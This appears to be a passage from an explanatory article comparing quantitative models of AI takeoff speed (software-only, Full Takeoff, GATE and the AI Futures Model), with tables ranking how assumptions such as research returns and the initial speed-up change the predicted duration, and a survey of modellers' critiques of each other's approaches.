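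### Why more feedback loops can go with a slower takeoff

Adding a feedback loop to a model while keeping everything else the same can only speed up takeoff, but models with more loops usually differ in other ways too. In the 2×2 table above, a software-only takeoff with an eightfold initial speed-up takes 1.05 years, while a takeoff with growing chips and no initial speed-up takes 4.0 years. These two changes account for much of the difference between the software-only model and Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which starts at recent growth rates.

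Measuring takeoff from before AI can do all the research has a similar effect. Suppose AI speeds up software research by a factor of 1.3 (roughly Davidson's guess for 20% automation) over the first two orders of magnitude and by a factor of 8 over the next two. With chips fixed and $r$ equal to 1, all four orders of magnitude take 3.7 years, but the last two take only six months. A model that measures takeoff from full automation would count only those six months.

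The predicted durations also depend on where each model ends takeoff. In the Full Takeoff Model, takeoff lasts until AI could do every cognitive task, so one group of hard-to-automate tasks outside AI research can lengthen it by years without slowing the software loop.

The models also assume different rates of software progress before investment takes off. Davidson's cautious 2023 assumption was a doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, software alone would take 33 years to improve by four orders of magnitude, compared with 8.4 years if it tripled annually. In the simulation, investment and help from AI make progress much faster than Davidson's initial rate, but it starts from a low base.

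A lower $r$ explains less of this disagreement because the two values are close. Davidson used 1.25 in 2023, and the median in the software-only model is 1.2. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since Davidson halved an estimate to get his figure, whereas Davidson and Houlden raised theirs to about 4 and then lowered it to account for fixed compute and worsening returns. A lower $r$ matters more in the AI Futures Model, where the median of the equivalent ratio is 0.79.

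A model can also include a loop but make it weak. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI increases spending on chips only by making the whole economy grow faster. If AI raises world output growth from 3% to 5% a year, growth in chip spending rises only from 22% to 24%. Davidson called this assumption conservative in *Takeoff speeds report*, because people would probably direct a disproportionate amount of AI labour towards making chips.

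Bottlenecks explain why a more detailed model can be slower. When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model, the date for AI that matches the best human programmers moved back by about five years at the median inputs. The developers attribute roughly:

- two years to a smaller effect from AI's help with research, partly because the old model had not properly allowed for diminishing returns;
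- one year to including experiment compute;
- one year to slower expected growth in compute and staff;
- one year to other changes in the inputs.

These changes affect a date rather than the length of takeoff. But the predicted takeoff also became slower, mostly because the developers now expect AI's research taste to improve more slowly. Compute growth, which they added at the same time, offset only part of the slowdown.

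### Which assumptions matter most

The common distance also allows a rough ranking of the assumptions. The baseline for the next table is an $r$ of 1.2, an eightfold initial speed-up, software that had been tripling each year, a fixed stock of chips, and Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.3 for $p$, which corresponds to lambda. Under these assumptions, AI gains four orders of magnitude in 0.84 years. Each row then changes one assumption. The ranges for $r$, the initial speed-up and $p$ also come from Davidson and Houlden.

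| Assumption | Range | Slowest | Fastest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 16 years | 0.45 years | 35 |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 times | 3.4 years | 0.21 years | 16 |
| Earlier pace of software progress | 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year | 2.3 years | 0.40 years | 5.7 |
| Distance | 1 to 8 orders of magnitude | 1.4 years | 0.25 years | 5.5 |
| Parallel research ($p$) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.94 years | 0.68 years | 1.4 |
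| Growth of chips | None to 3.3-fold a year | 0.84 years | 0.77 years | 1.1 |

The ranking depends on the distance. Over one order of magnitude, $r$ changes the time by only a factor of 2.2, while the initial speed-up changes it by a factor of 16. Most of the effect of $r$ comes from low values. Raising it from 1.2 to 3.6 shortens the time by less than five months, while lowering it to 0.4 adds 15 years. Growth in chips ranks last only because the calculation starts with fast software. The earlier tables show how much it matters when software is slow.

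The ranking of inputs is different in economy-wide models. The amount of training needed for full automation and how widely training requirements vary across tasks are among the most important inputs in both GATE and Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis of the Full Takeoff Model, because both models depend on an estimate of how far AI is from being able to do every task. The software-only model starts after AI can already do AI research, so uncertainty about that distance affects the start date instead of the duration.

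Davidson ran each of his scenarios with and without AI's help in research and production. The comparison shows how much the other inputs can outweigh the feedback from AI.

| Scenario | Years from 20% to 100% without AI's help | With AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, best guess | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Medium timelines, best guess | 14.0 | 5.0 |
| Long timelines, best guess | 63.6 | 15.7 |
| Medium timelines, aggressive | 0.9 | 0.4 |
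| Medium timelines, conservative | 46.5 | 27.0 |

AI's help shortens these takeoffs by a factor of 1.7 to 4.5, whereas the aggressive and conservative versions of the medium scenario differ almost 70-fold in length. The aggressive version takes less than a year even without AI's help, presumably because the gap is small and spending rises quickly enough to cross it. A short takeoff in an economy-wide model is therefore not always evidence of strong feedback loops.

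Estimates of duration also depend on when takeoff starts. In the AI Futures Model, 17% of all simulations have a feedback loop at least as strong as the median one in the *AI 2027* model. Among simulations in which AI matches the best programmers in 2027, the share is about 35%. The share is higher because the same inputs that make AI helpful to researchers early on also make it improve quickly later. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, was not sure that this relationship is right, because he thought a late takeoff might be extremely fast, as companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then.

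### What modellers think of each other's approaches

Davidson has worked on both kinds of model, and he did not turn to software-only modelling because he rejected the earlier approach. He and Houlden say their software-only model includes less than the earlier one but treats software progress after full automation more carefully. Davidson then returned to modelling several feedback loops in the 2026 paper with Halperin, Houlden and Korinek.

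Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* helps to explain why the later model needs an initial speed-up. It considers AI that improves its own software after full automation. If the second doubling of the AI's total output required no more work than the first, it would take half as long, because there would be twice as much labour. With any diminishing returns, it would take more than half as long. The pace therefore cannot increase tenfold from one doubling to the next unless some other input, such as compute, also grows very fast. Davidson concluded that a sudden takeoff would probably come from the transition to full automation. The software-only model takes the speed-up from that transition as an input, with a median of 8, and simulates what follows.

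Davidson also thought some well-known arguments did too little to establish how long takeoff would last. Christiano had argued that slightly worse AI would transform the world before incredibly intelligent AI arrived. Davidson agreed, but replied that the slightly worse AI might arrive only a second earlier, so continuous progress could still be fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued in 2013 that returns to improving intelligence were high enough for an intelligence explosion. Davidson found Yudkowsky's arguments compatible with takeoffs of anywhere from 1 to 30 years, because Yudkowsky did not quantify the returns or the time AI would take to automate research.

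The AI Futures Model's developers criticize both kinds of model. They write that the creators of GATE and the Full Takeoff Model never claimed to model the period after full automation well. They also object that Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into an equivalent number of extra workers, and consider measuring research taste much more natural. Tadepalli similarly objects that the basic equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. This objection matters less for the initial speed-up than for the later doublings, because the software-only model starts with AI researchers as capable as the people they replace.

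Researchers at Epoch AI, which built GATE, have put more emphasis on automation across the whole economy. Potlogea and Ho explain that AI workers can multiply much faster than people, and that in many standard growth models this larger workforce makes growth explosive. Their argument is about economic growth more than the speed of AI research. Epoch's researchers designed GATE to connect economists with people who work on AI, and they value its qualitative lessons more than its exact numbers.

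Doubts about the software loop are another reason to include the rest of the economy. Ege Erdil, who discussed GATE in the Future of Life Institute's *How Close Are We to AGI?*, is one of the two sceptics who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last more than one order of magnitude. If this is right, software might improve eight times as fast for one order of magnitude, then return to tripling each year. The first order of magnitude would take about three months, and the other three would take 6.3 years if chips stay fixed or 3.0 years if chips grow 3.3-fold a year. Anyone who holds this view therefore needs a model of chips and investment to estimate how long takeoff lasts.

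In *GATE review*, Greenblatt wrote that GATE's inputs were very different from what he thought likely and less intuitive to set than the Full Takeoff Model's. A reader of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* called the Full Takeoff Model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff", where AGI means AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks.

Kokotajlo later gave that title to the AI Futures Model, at least for AI that automates its own research, but trusted its takeoff speeds less than its dates. In December 2025, he thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular inputs. Davidson and Houlden put more emphasis on the inputs, and say their estimate of how far software can improve is especially uncertain. The calculations above partly support both views. Whether to include an initial speed-up is a choice about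 the model's structure, but speed-ups of 2 and 32 produce very different takeoffs in the same model.
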